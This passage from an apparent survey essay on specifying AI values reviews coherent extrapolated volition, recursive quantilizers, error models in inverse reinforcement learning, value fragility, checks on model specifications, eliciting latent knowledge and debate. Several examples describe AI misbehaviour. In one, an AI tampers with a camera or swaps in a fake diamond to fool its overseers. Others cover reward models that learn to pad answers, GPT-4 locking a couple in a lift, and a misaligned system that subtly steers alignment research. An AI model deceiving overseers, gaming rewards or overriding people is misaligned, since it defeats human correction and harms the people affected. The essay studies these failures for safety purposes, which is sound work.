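A reduction passes the agreement test if people who disagree about the original problem disagree less about the moved part. Two children who cannot agree on how to share a cake may agree that one will cut it and the other will choose. If they instead agree that the fairer parent should cut it but name different parents, the proposal fails the test.

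A reduction passes the tolerance test if getting the moved part roughly right gives a roughly right result. A valid reduction can fail this test. Suppose a city with 1,000 street junctions wants kiosks at as many junctions as possible, with no two at opposite ends of the same street. A planner can solve this by finding the fewest junctions that need cameras for every street to have a camera at one end or both. No street then joins two junctions without cameras, so all of those junctions can have kiosks. If the minimum is 490 cameras, there is room for 510 kiosks. But finding the minimum is slow, so the planner might use a quick method that never places more than twice as many cameras as necessary. It could place 980, which would leave room for only 20 kiosks. Doubling the number of cameras would thus cut the number of kiosks by a factor of more than 25. Computer scientists therefore treat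 reductions that preserve approximate answers as a separate and more demanding kind.

The termination test applies when whoever receives a problem can pass it on. It requires each step to pass on something simpler, until someone can finish the work without further help. To sort 1,024 cards, a person can give half to each of two helpers, who divide their piles in the same way. After ten rounds each helper holds a single card, which needs no sorting, and the helpers then merge the cards into larger and larger sorted piles. If each helper passed on the whole pile, nobody would sort anything. A proposal also fails if the chain ends with someone who needs the answer to the original problem.

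The three accepted reductions do not pass all five tests.

| Test | Encryption key | Proof kernel | Dennett's inner agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Passes: 16 bytes | Passes: about 400 lines in HOL Light | Passes: each agent does much less than the whole person |
| Detection | Passes for a wrong key, often fails for a stolen one | Passes: a proof of a contradiction exposes an error | Passes in part: experiments can test what some of the agents do |
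| Agreement | Passes: people with opposed aims rely on the same ciphers | Mostly passes: few people dispute the rules, though some reject the axiom of choice | Mixed: philosophers dispute how much of the mind it explains |
| Tolerance | Fails: one wrong bit makes a message unreadable | Fails: one bad rule can let in any false theorem | Passes: people survive the loss of single neurons |
| Termination | Passes: users can guard the key directly | Passes: people can read the kernel themselves | Passes: a machine can replace the simplest agents |

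Keys and kernels both have to be exactly right, and engineers accept this because both are small. A computer can copy 16 bytes without error, and many people can read 400 lines of code. A moved part that had to be exact but was large and hard to check would be much less attractive. Failing the termination test is worse, because if everyone in the chain passes the problem on, nobody solves it, and success on the other four tests cannot make up for that.

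### Handing the question to an idealised process

The termination test applies most directly to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity in *Superintelligence* (2014). Designers who use this approach specify a process for working out what is good, instead of specifying what is good, and leave the AI to carry out the process or estimate its result. They might do this because they expect to have moral blind spots. If an ancient Greek had written the values of his city into a powerful machine, he might have made slavery permanent.

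The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Roughly, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where those extrapolated wishes agree.

This seems to work well for the smoker, who already wishes she did not smoke and would only wish it more if she learned more about the harm. But another person might become devout if she read one set of books first, and a convinced atheist if she started with another. Saying that she should "know more" does not settle which books she should read first. Designers could leave the choice to a wiser version of her, but they would then have to say which changes make her wiser, which raises the same difficulty. They could end the regress by choosing the order themselves, but they would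 then be relying on their own normative assumption about what counts as thinking better.

The requirement that wishes agree limits the damage. If the devout and atheist versions of her want opposite things, the AI has no instruction to impose either, and it can still act on everything they both want. But someone has to decide how much disagreement should stop it and whose wishes count. Coherent extrapolated volition therefore passes the termination test only once designers have made these choices. The choices may be much easier than listing all human values, but designers can't leave them to the process, because it can't start until they are made.

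Christiano proposed a more formal version in 2012. Designers would start with an exact mathematical description of a particular person and of a simulated environment in which she has a very powerful computer and as much time as she likes. They would then define the AI's goal as whatever she would eventually write down. Nobody has to say what is good, and the AI only has to reason about what she would write. This makes it clear where the chain ends, but it also makes errors hard to detect. If she went mad after a thousand years alone, or talked herself into something monstrous, her answer would still be correct by definition. To recognise the mistake, people would need another way to judge her answer, such as their own sense of what is good or a way to check how she reached it.

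### Recursive quantilizers and what each level must preserve

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, tried to design a system in which no level of the specification is final. *Learning Normativity* starts from the idea that norms come from complex negotiations between people, so they need not result from maximising a fixed set of values. In a later post, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski assumes that people cannot write a perfect loss function, a perfect account of how to learn one, or a perfect account of how to learn to learn one. But they can give useful feedback at each level, so he wants a system that learns at all of them and shares lessons between them. Information about how to favour simple explanations, for instance, is useful at every level.

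Demski gave his reasons in a discussion with Shah under the post. He said researchers kept running into the same kinds of problem at different levels, and each time it was tempting to retreat to the next level up. He took the relocation charge seriously, and hoped to answer it with a theory of all the levels together, which would solve the general problem or at least provide tools for understanding it.

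His building block is the quantilizer, which makes a limited effort to find good options. It starts with a distribution of options that people consider fairly safe, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of them. If a random option from the whole distribution has a probability c of being catastrophic, the quantilizer's choice is catastrophic with a probability of at most c/q. For example, if c is one in a million and q is 1 per cent, the risk is at most one in 10,000, because even if all the catastrophic options are in the top 1 per cent, they are only 100 times as common there as in the whole distribution.

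In Demski's scheme, the options are question-answering systems. People supply a starting distribution and a way of scoring the systems, and a quantilizer picks some of them. The next round uses the chosen systems to propose a safer distribution and a better way of scoring. The process repeats until it reaches an equilibrium, where the systems would go on choosing systems like themselves. The first round always uses human feedback literally, but later rounds can interpret it more intelligently, for example by recognising that someone gave the wrong rating by accident.

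A process can reach an equilibrium without reaching the right one. For example, repeatedly replacing a number x with (3x − x³)/2 moves it towards 1 if x starts at 0.1, and towards −1 if it starts at −0.1. The rule gives no reason to prefer either result. Demski has a similar worry about values. He expects many internally consistent value systems to exist, each of which would attract the process from some set of starting points. If the process started near the wrong one, it could settle on values that are coherent but catastrophic. A single bad scoring rule, picked by chance along the way, could also lead to bad choices in every round that depends on it.

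Demski also worried about the risk bound. If each round drew its options from the output of the last, the bound in the example above would rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100 after a second round and to 1 after a third, which rules nothing out. He suggested that each round might get better at recognising catastrophes, so that later rounds added less risk. If the first round carried a risk of one in 10,000 and each later round added half as much as the one before, the total would stay below one in 5,000 however many rounds there were. But he did not see how to argue that the improvement would be large enough, and he had begun to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

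Shah argued that if early feedback affects how the system interprets later feedback, a bad start could make it ignore every correction. But if the order makes no difference, it is hard to see how the system could get better at interpreting feedback. Demski answered that designers could, in principle, restart the training whenever they received new feedback. The system would then interpret all the feedback literally in the first round and refine that interpretation in later rounds. Shah still thought that the first few pieces of feedback might lock in a bad interpretation of the rest, and the two did not resolve the disagreement.

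Shah also argued that any story about why such a system is safe depends on a property he called X. People have to get X right at the start, and the system has to preserve it whenever it learns something new, modifies itself or builds a successor. This resembles mathematical induction, where an infinite series of steps is harmless as long as the first has the property and each step passes it on. But it moves the problem to X. X also has to hold in conditions nobody planned for, and Shah gave the arrival of COVID as an example.

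He was pessimistic about using human values as X, because they are so complex that even humans do not get them right. He preferred a more modest X, such as a rule that the system uses a safe default outside a list of approved situations, which people could extend as they learned more. Leaving a safe situation off the list would only make the system less useful, but adding a dangerous one could be disastrous. Designers who know this can leave a situation off the list when they are unsure about it.

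Demski was less confident that people could state a good X once and for all. One candidate is corrigibility, which roughly means that a system stays open to correction and cautious about its own values. Demski thought this caution had to extend to the system's own idea of what caution requires, and he doubted that anyone could specify it well at any fixed level. Shah did not think a method had to work for arbitrarily capable systems. He wanted people to be able to notice when a method was failing and fix it before going further. Demski replied that a system even slightly smarter than any human, with slightly wrong values, might subtly influence people and steer alignment research. If so, the people Shah relies on to notice the failure might miss it.

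## Whether the moved part is smaller, and how exact it must be

An error model could be easier to specify than human values because it is shorter or because it can contain more mistakes and still work. Neither property guarantees the other. An encryption key is short but fails if one character is wrong, while a street map is large and stays useful with a few house numbers wrong.

### How much there is to write down

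The case for value learning starts from Ng and Russell's observation that a reward function is usually far more compact than the policy it produces. In the Minecraft game that Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues built for *AssistanceZero*, for example, a player builds a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 places, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. The reward function adds a point for every block placed or broken that brings the grid closer to the plan, and subtracts a point for every one that takes it further away. Picking out one of the 10<sup>400</sup> possible plans takes about 1,330 bits, or 166 bytes. A table of what to do in every arrangement of blocks would need up to 10<sup>1100</sup> entries.

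The table makes the policy look bigger than it is. A good builder's policy can also be written as "add a missing block or remove a wrong one", which is only a few words longer than the plan. As Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about program length implies, a policy never contains much more information than a reward function and planner that produce it. But the pair can contain more than the policy. Suppose a person takes 5 units of value now over 8 later because she halves the value of anything delayed. Her policy contains only that choice. The 8 and the halving are extra information in the pair, since someone who valued the later reward at 4 and discounted nothing would choose the same way. If Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture is right, this extra information is substantial for real people, and writing out their wants and errors in full would take more work than copying their behaviour.

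In value learning, though, designers have to write out only the error model. *Complexity of value*, a wiki entry that Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, claims that an AI's preferences would have to contain a large amount of data for it to do the right things without looking at humans any further. A value learner could get much of that data by looking at humans, without anyone writing it down. The size test therefore compares the error model with human values, and nobody has measured either. The anchoring experiments suggest that a full error model would be long. The best counterargument is that designers can reuse it. In the Minecraft game, one model of how people build serves all 10<sup>400</sup> plans, and an error model that fitted many people would save even more writing.

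### Mistakes that change only the scale

Suppose a person picks A over B 73 per cent of the time. Under noisy rationality, the gap in value between A and B, multiplied by her reliability λ, is then about 1. A learner that assumes λ = 1 infers a gap of about 1, and a learner that assumes λ = 2 infers a gap of about 0.5. They can't both be right about the gap, but both rank A above B. If she also picks B over C 88 per cent of the time, the learners infer gaps between B and C of about 2 and 1 respectively. They agree that the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, so both would choose B for her over a coin flip between A and C.

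Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this. A learner that assumes noisy rationality and sees the person's whole policy will rank all policies correctly even if its λ is wrong. No other mistake about how the person chooses guarantees a correct ranking. A learner that only has to identify the best policies can tolerate a wider range of people, namely anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best one most often. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also finds that a misjudged noise level only multiplies the learned reward by a constant, as long as the result stays within the method's size limit.

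But the same λ has to apply to all her choices. Say she chooses lunches carefully, with λ = 2, and pensions carelessly, with λ = 0.5, and picks the better option 73 per cent of the time in both cases. The true gaps are 0.5 for lunches and 2 for pensions. A learner that assumes λ = 1 infers a gap of 1 for both, so it calculates that she would lose nothing from a deal that gives her the better lunch and the worse pension. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) similarly objects that, when language models are trained on human feedback, methods that set one λ for a whole scenario give less weight to every answer in it, including answers from raters who avoided the bias.

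The theorem also assumes unlimited data. *MAVRL* (2026) tests a learner that assumes λ = 5 on simulated people who choose with λ = 0.01. At λ = 0.01, a person picks an option that is better by one point only 50.25 per cent of the time, and it would take about 160,000 comparisons for that lead to reach twice its standard error. With much less data, the choices are almost indistinguishable from chance, whereas λ = 5 implies that people pick the better option 99 per cent of the time.

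### Mistakes that change the order

When the person takes 5 now over 8 later, a learner that doesn't know about the halving will wrongly conclude that the later reward is worth less to her than 5. No change of scale can correct that error. If the learner then had to choose for her between the same two rewards, both arriving next year, it would give her the smaller one.

Knowing about the halving helps, but the learner can then infer from her choice only that the later reward is worth less than 10. It needs more evidence, so suppose she would also rather wait for the later reward than take 3 now. The table shows what a learner infers from both choices, depending on how much of a reward's value it assumes she counts after the delay.

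| Share of value assumed to survive the delay | Inferred worth of the later reward | Compared with 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 6 to 10 | Higher |
| 0.6 | 5 to 8.3 | Higher |
| 0.8 | 3.75 to 6.25 | Undecided |
| 1 (no bias) | 3 to 5 | Lower |

A learner that assumes 0.6 still gets the order right, so the error model does not have to be exact here. Ignoring the bias altogether reverses the order.

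*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a similar failure in a simulated grid. A person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a reward at the bottom because she cannot see the one at the top. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. In randomly generated environments and a driving task, a learner that knew the person's bias did better with some biases than others, but these differences were far smaller than the harm from always assuming noisy rationality. Some biases even helped a learner with the right model, because errors can carry information. A person who picks A over B 73 per cent of the time reveals roughly how much better she thinks A is, while a perfectly rational person, who always picks A, reveals only that it is better.

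### Whether a small mistake stays small

Nobody will ever have a perfect error model, so the effect of a slightly wrong one matters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, report one bad result and one good one. The bad result is that, in tasks with continuous actions, a person's policy can be arbitrarily close to the assumed one and still lead the learner to a badly wrong reward function, with a squared error more than half of the largest possible. Their proof alters the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data. They consider this unlikely in practice, since nothing would make real biases line up with a dataset in that way.

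The encouraging result is a bound that holds when behaviour responds smoothly to reward. Roughly, this means that raising the reward for chocolate must never make a person who already prefers it switch to vanilla. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most (2/c) × D, where D measures how far the assumed policy is from the true one, averaged over the situations the person actually encounters, and c measures how sharply her behaviour singles out one reward function. If D is 0.02 and c is 1, the typical error is at most 0.2. If c is 0.1, the limit rises to about 0.63, which barely narrows down a parameter between 0 and 1. Halving D always halves the bound on the squared error, so better error models help, but the bound is useful only if c is large enough. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that violates the smoothness condition.

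They then tested several biases. In three small grids, simulated people could settle for a nearby reward of 1 or risk passing lava to reach a larger one, and each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in the wrong direction. Some of these people underestimated that chance, and others were short-sighted. In the video game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the landing pad's position from the flights of ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players, then gradually moved the learner's assumed model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards that imitation. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved as the model got closer to the imitation. No small error in the model produced a terrible estimate in any of these tests.

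Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They object that the distance Hong and colleagues use can be tiny between reward functions that favour opposite behaviour, such as one that gives A a reward of 0.001 and one that gives it −0.001, and that the bound assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. Their own distance runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that if the learner's discount factor is even slightly wrong, a distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed. (They describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, although by their formula it is an angle of 60 degrees.) In 2022 they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct result.

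A small error in the assumed discount factor can matter a lot. Suppose a learner assumes that a person's discount factor is 0.9, meaning that each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. One candidate reward function gives her 900 for entering a certain room and takes away 1,000 when she leaves it one step later. At 0.9, the loss counts for 900 when she enters, so passing through is worth nothing, and the learner can't tell this function from one that attaches no rewards to the room. But if her real discount factor is 0.91, the loss counts for 910 and each visit is worth −10. If everything else she cares about is worth around 1, a machine that used this function with the correct factor would arrange her life around avoiding the room. With larger rewards and losses, an even smaller error would do the same damage. This matters in practice because published estimates of how people discount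 the future vary a lot.

Skalse and Abate also prove that very different rewards can produce nearly the same behaviour. At λ = 1, a person who picks A 50.1 per cent of the time and one who picks it 49.9 per cent of the time have opposite preferences but behave almost identically. This result seems less worrying, because people who are nearly indifferent lose little when a machine gets their preference backwards. The room is more serious because the error there can be much larger than anything the person cares about.

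The two groups' results are compatible, because Skalse and Abate ask what anyone can guarantee and Hong and colleagues measure what usually happens. Lunar Lander also has no equivalent of the hidden room, since the researchers already knew that the goal was to land on the pad and left only the pad's position for the learner to infer. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions could remove their worst cases, but the true function must still be among those that remain. Designers can therefore make a learner more tolerant of a wrong error model by building in more information about what people's values look like, but that information is part of what they hoped to avoid specifying.

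Later work extends the theory to more realistic models of people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, work out how precisely behaviour identifies the rewards of people who discount hyperbolically, like the smoker. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that a person's policy stays fixed. Someone new to a city may take the slow road for a week before she finds the fast one, and an algorithm that assumes she already knows both might conclude that she likes the slow road.

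### The human model behind a large assistance game

Assistance games need a model of the human too. In the Minecraft game, Laidlaw and colleagues showed each player a house plan as a transparent overlay. The assistant couldn't see the plan and had to infer what to build from the player's actions.

They compared eight human models. Two pursued the reward directly, and one of these approximated noisy rationality. Three imitated recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions, nine of them with an experienced player helping. The other three combined this imitation with planning towards the goal. The table compares three of the eight with real players. Cross entropy measures how badly a model predicts what people do when they build alone, so lower is better.

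| Human model | Cross entropy | Share of the house finished alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The noisily rational model builds far too well and predicts real players very badly. The imitation model predicts them best but builds too slowly, apparently because its small errors accumulate. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation with planning. In simulation, an assistant trained with this model built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the simulated player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert.

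This is good evidence that a human model can be useful without being exact, and that researchers can sometimes build one from very little data. But Laidlaw and colleagues had given the players their goals, so they could match every recorded action with the plan behind it. Value learners usually lack this advantage, because nobody can hand people a plan of their values and record how they carry it out. Knowing the goals supplied the assumption that, as Armstrong and Mindermann prove, cannot be derived from behaviour. Mistakes in the game were also easy to correct. When the assistant built the walls too high, the player broke one block, and the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

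*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to conversation, with a language model playing the user. The assistant's model of the user differs from the model that simulates users in the tests, so the assistant has to work with a somewhat inaccurate model. Real people may still differ from simulated users in ways that both models miss.

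### How fragile human values are

Mistakes about human values may do much more harm than a misplaced block. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that a future without detailed, reliable inheritance from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". He imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, and so replays one highly optimised experience forever. Another mind has the feelings people enjoy but does not care what they are about, so it feels that it has made great discoveries without making any. Yudkowsky thinks more than one value is such that omitting it alone would be fatal, though he does not say this of every value.

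A small calculation shows why an omission can be much worse than an inaccuracy. Suppose a machine divides its effort between enjoyment and variety in shares x and y that add up to 1, and the true value of the result is √(xy). The best split is half and half, which is worth 0.5. A machine that gives enjoyment a little too much weight, and maximises x<sup>0.6</sup>y<sup>0.4</sup>, chooses 0.6 and 0.4, which is worth 0.49, a loss of only 2 per cent. A machine that leaves out variety puts all its effort into enjoyment, and the result is worth nothing. If variety merely added to the total, as in √x + √y, leaving it out would reduce the value by 29 per cent. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on some values being essential to the worth of all the others.

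*On the fragility of values* likewise argues that values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out in full, but fragile while people are still defining them. Suppose a machine maximises human values plus some irrelevant goal that can add at most 1 unit. It will never give up more than 1 unit of human value, because the irrelevant goal could not make up for the loss. A commenter there points out that people may get plenty of something without anyone aiming at it, as the modern world does with carbon dioxide. Perhaps a machine that ignored variety would produce some anyway. Yudkowsky's essay anticipates this argument in the case of boredom. He expects most machines to explore only as long as exploring is useful, and then to repeat the best thing they have found.

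An error model can cause this kind of omission. For example, a person might eat pizza on four days out of five and salad on the fifth, because she gets tired of pizza. A learner that assumes noisy rationality with λ = 1 treats the salads as mistakes and infers that pizza's reward is about 1.4 higher than salad's. A machine that maximized this reward function would give her pizza every day. Changing λ would not help, because the learner would still treat her wish for variety as noise.

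Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, has questioned how fragile value is. She notes that the usual examples involve someone writing a description of value by hand and leaving out something important, like describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A system that learns from examples also represents faces imperfectly, but most of the faces it generates look like faces. She guesses that learned values would likewise be much closer to the real ones than anything written by hand.

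The usual reply is that a machine maximising a learned model of value will favour options that the model mistakenly rates too highly. Carlsmith (2024) also makes optimisation a condition in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, which defines fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a mild form of the problem in language models, which can learn to give repetitive or long-winded answers that score well but that people dislike. A reward model may be accurate on the answers it was trained on but not on the different answers that optimisation favours.

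*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits such a reward into a true part and a spurious part. Suppose that 80 per cent of an answer's score reflects its quality and 20 per cent its length, because good answers in the training data happened to be long. A short answer with a quality of 0.9 and a length score of 0 gets 0.72, while a padded answer with a quality of 0.7 and the maximum length score of 1 gets 0.76. The model learns to pad, even though the score was a good guide to quality in the training data. Grace's comparison with faces supports learned values when a machine produces typical examples, but less so when it searches for the highest score.

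Grace also argues that the usual case for fragility assumes an AI that takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can modify or replace them along the way. Law and social pressure already keep corporations and political processes roughly in line, even though these don't share most people's values. On her view, how exact an error model must be depends on how quickly people can correct its mistakes compared with how quickly the AI gains influence. If Yudkowsky is right and correction comes too late, an otherwise accurate error model that treats one essential value as noise could still lose nearly everything.

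## Whether errors in the moved part are easier to detect

People can correct an AI's values along the way, as Grace hopes, only if they notice when the values are wrong. That requires only recognising a wrong answer, which is sometimes far easier than finding the right one. Someone who factors 8051 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime will fail 22 times before reaching 83, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly for larger numbers. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing time on a single processor core, and an ordinary computer can check their answer in well under a second.

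Because of this gap, a person who cannot factor large numbers can buy a factorisation from a stranger she does not trust. She can multiply the factors and reject every wrong answer, however many the stranger submits. This check would also reveal a missing factor, because the product would be wrong.

When the claim is about what someone values, the nearest equivalent is to show her the result and ask whether it is what she wanted. This works well for a haircut. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why such a check can work even without a precise standard. They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, as a mathematical proof does, and fuzzy if it does not. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, but almost anyone can judge the answer. The check is unreliable for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically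 wrong. Omissions are one likely source of such errors, since a person can confirm that every item on a list of her values belongs there and still not notice that the list omits variety, which she also values.

### Reading a specification and applying it

Written principles look easier to check than an error model, because anyone can read them and object. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, searched for contradictions in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave. They split the document into 405 rules, which make about 82,000 pairs, and had a language model examine groups of related rules. For each contradiction it reported, the model had to describe a situation in which both rules apply and no response can satisfy both. For example, one rule forbids an assistant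 from changing anything in a text that the user did not ask it to change, and another requires it to produce code that runs. If a user asks the assistant to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and return only the code, it has to break one of the rules.

The language model reported 13 contradictions, and the researchers confirmed five of them by hand. As with factoring, a long search is followed by a short check. But this method finds only contradictions, so a specification that was consistent but wrong would pass.

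It is much harder to foresee what a machine will do with a rule. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, had GPT-4 operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. They told it that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, and that a couple who seemed unaware of this wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked the couple in the lift to keep them safe. It released them after being told that some time had passed, on the grounds that holding them longer might do more harm than good.

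The researchers then paraphrased 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and asked five other models whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. On 20 of the rules, the five judges split in more than half of the conversations. Unanimity is a demanding standard, since five independent judges who each gave the less common answer 15 per cent of the time would split in 56 per cent of cases. But on the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the judges split in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

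Models that share a specification can also behave very differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated hundreds of thousands of requests that force a choice between two values, such as a demand for a punchy claim about cost savings with no caveats. They scored each response from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). After removing near-duplicates, they had 26,295 requests on which at least two of five OpenAI models scored three or more points apart.

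Three judge models read the Model Spec and voted on whether the responses complied. In a random sample of the requests, all five OpenAI models passed on 76.1 per cent. In a sample of requests with strong disagreement, all five passed on only 17.9 per cent and all five failed on 5.1 per cent. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so the figures do not describe everyday use.

The judges disagreed with each other too. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1 per cent of 5,000 responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5 per cent and OpenAI's o3 with 35.5 per cent. Their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One response gave a homeschooling parent a science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. o3 passed it because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because it left out well-established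 theories. Both identified the omission, but the specification does not settle whether an omission can make an account inaccurate.

*BMMS* (2026), which measures how well models follow such documents, found a similar spread. On the same 40 test prompts, its three judges counted 14, 9 and 17 hard-constraint violations by GPT-4o. But they ranked the tested models in almost the same order, so such judges are probably more reliable for comparing two models than for measuring how often either goes wrong.

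A single judge can even interpret the same rule in two ways. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six judge models on 500 scenarios with a simplified version of the Model Spec. In one scenario, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule on regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given all 57 rules. The judges contradicted themselves in this way in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of scenarios with two rules, and in roughly 40 to 80 per cent with all 57.

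Some of that rise may come from false positives adding up over many questions. If a judge answered 57 separate questions per scenario and wrongly reported a violation 2 per cent of the time, it would do so at least once in 68 per cent of scenarios. But Liao and colleagues compared the verdicts rule by rule. Depending on the judge, 65 to 79 per cent of the rules showed a significant change, almost always towards leniency in the full set. All six judges became less likely to find a violation of the rule against pursuing goals that nobody had given the model.

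Making judges more consistent does not make them right. Liao and colleagues trained one judge to match its verdicts on the full set of rules to its verdicts on single rules, but they consider the reverse equally valid. He and colleagues usually reduced disagreement by telling the judges how to read a rule, for instance narrowly and literally. The judges could then agree on a narrow reading even if the rule's writer meant it broadly.

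Another remedy is to add human verdicts on particular cases, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* recommends. OpenAI already does something similar when it tests its models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe 2026) reports compliance rates on 596 mostly everyday prompts, from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking. The grader is a language model that reads the whole Model Spec and, for each prompt, a short note on what compliance means, written or checked by a person. Guo and Wolfe write that the specification should be enough in theory, but that the notes make the grading more accurate.

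Critics can fairly object that people are again supplying judgements the text was supposed to make unnecessary, but each note covers a single case, so a reader can easily dispute it. A misreading that a model shares with its grader is harder to catch. *SpecEval* (2025) used developers' own models as judges and found average adherence of 84 per cent for the best Anthropic model and 79 per cent for the best OpenAI model. However, two models from the same company may misunderstand a rule in the same way.

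### A checker who sees only appearances

The judges in these tests could see the whole response, but a machine that acts in the world can change what people see. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video they would rate highest. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and people rate these just as highly because the video looks the same. More cameras would help, but a sufficiently capable AI might still fool them all.

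The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to forecast the false picture. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a component that answers questions using the predictor's internal workings. People would train it on situations simple enough that they know the truth, and hope that it also answers truthfully when they cannot follow what is happening. But training could produce either a direct translator, which puts what the predictor represents into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond there?"

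| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a false picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can give reliable training answers only for cases like those in the first two rows and for tampering clumsy enough to notice. Both reporters answer all of these correctly, so training does not favor the honest one. If the people answering make a mistake, the human simulator fits their answers better than the honest reporter does, because it copies the mistake.

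As with the smoker, more than one explanation fits the evidence. But whether a diamond is in a vault is a question of fact, so this difficulty arises even when nobody disagrees about values. Christiano and colleagues think that honest answers to quite narrow questions may be enough to define an acceptable goal even for a very powerful AI. If they are right, the value specification problem reduces to getting honest answers. To benefit, designers would need a way to make sure they had trained a direct translator.

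### Two AI systems and a human judge

Designers could help the checker by giving a second AI a reason to expose the first's errors. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposite answers and try to persuade a human judge. Suppose one system claims that 4,096 receipts add up to £90,000 and the other disputes it. The challenger asks for the total of each half, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to £90,000. If they do and £90,000 is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too. The challenger picks a wrong half and repeats the question. After twelve rounds they are arguing about a single receipt, which the judge can look at, and she has done twelve additions instead of the 4,095 needed to total all the receipts herself.

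Irving and colleagues showed that, in theory, debate lets a judge who can check only short arguments settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer took. The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which real debaters will not do. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many plausible steps that its opponent cannot find the flaw, even if the opponent knows there is one. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a version in which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. Their proof requires the argument to be stable, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities of its steps do not change the conclusion.

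Debate has done well in experiments where the judge lacks information that the debaters can quote. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, language models debated questions about stories the judges could not read. Human judges who followed the debates answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent for people who had neither the story nor a debate. The judges could see which quotations really came from the story. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges and found mixed results on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

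Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, think it is unclear whether existing forms of debate can determine if an advanced AI is safe. Debate splits a question into smaller claims and assumes that someone can judge each one correctly. In safety research, some of those claims are matters of judgement, such as how much we can learn about one model from an experiment on another. Splitting the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows how far this holds for alignment research.

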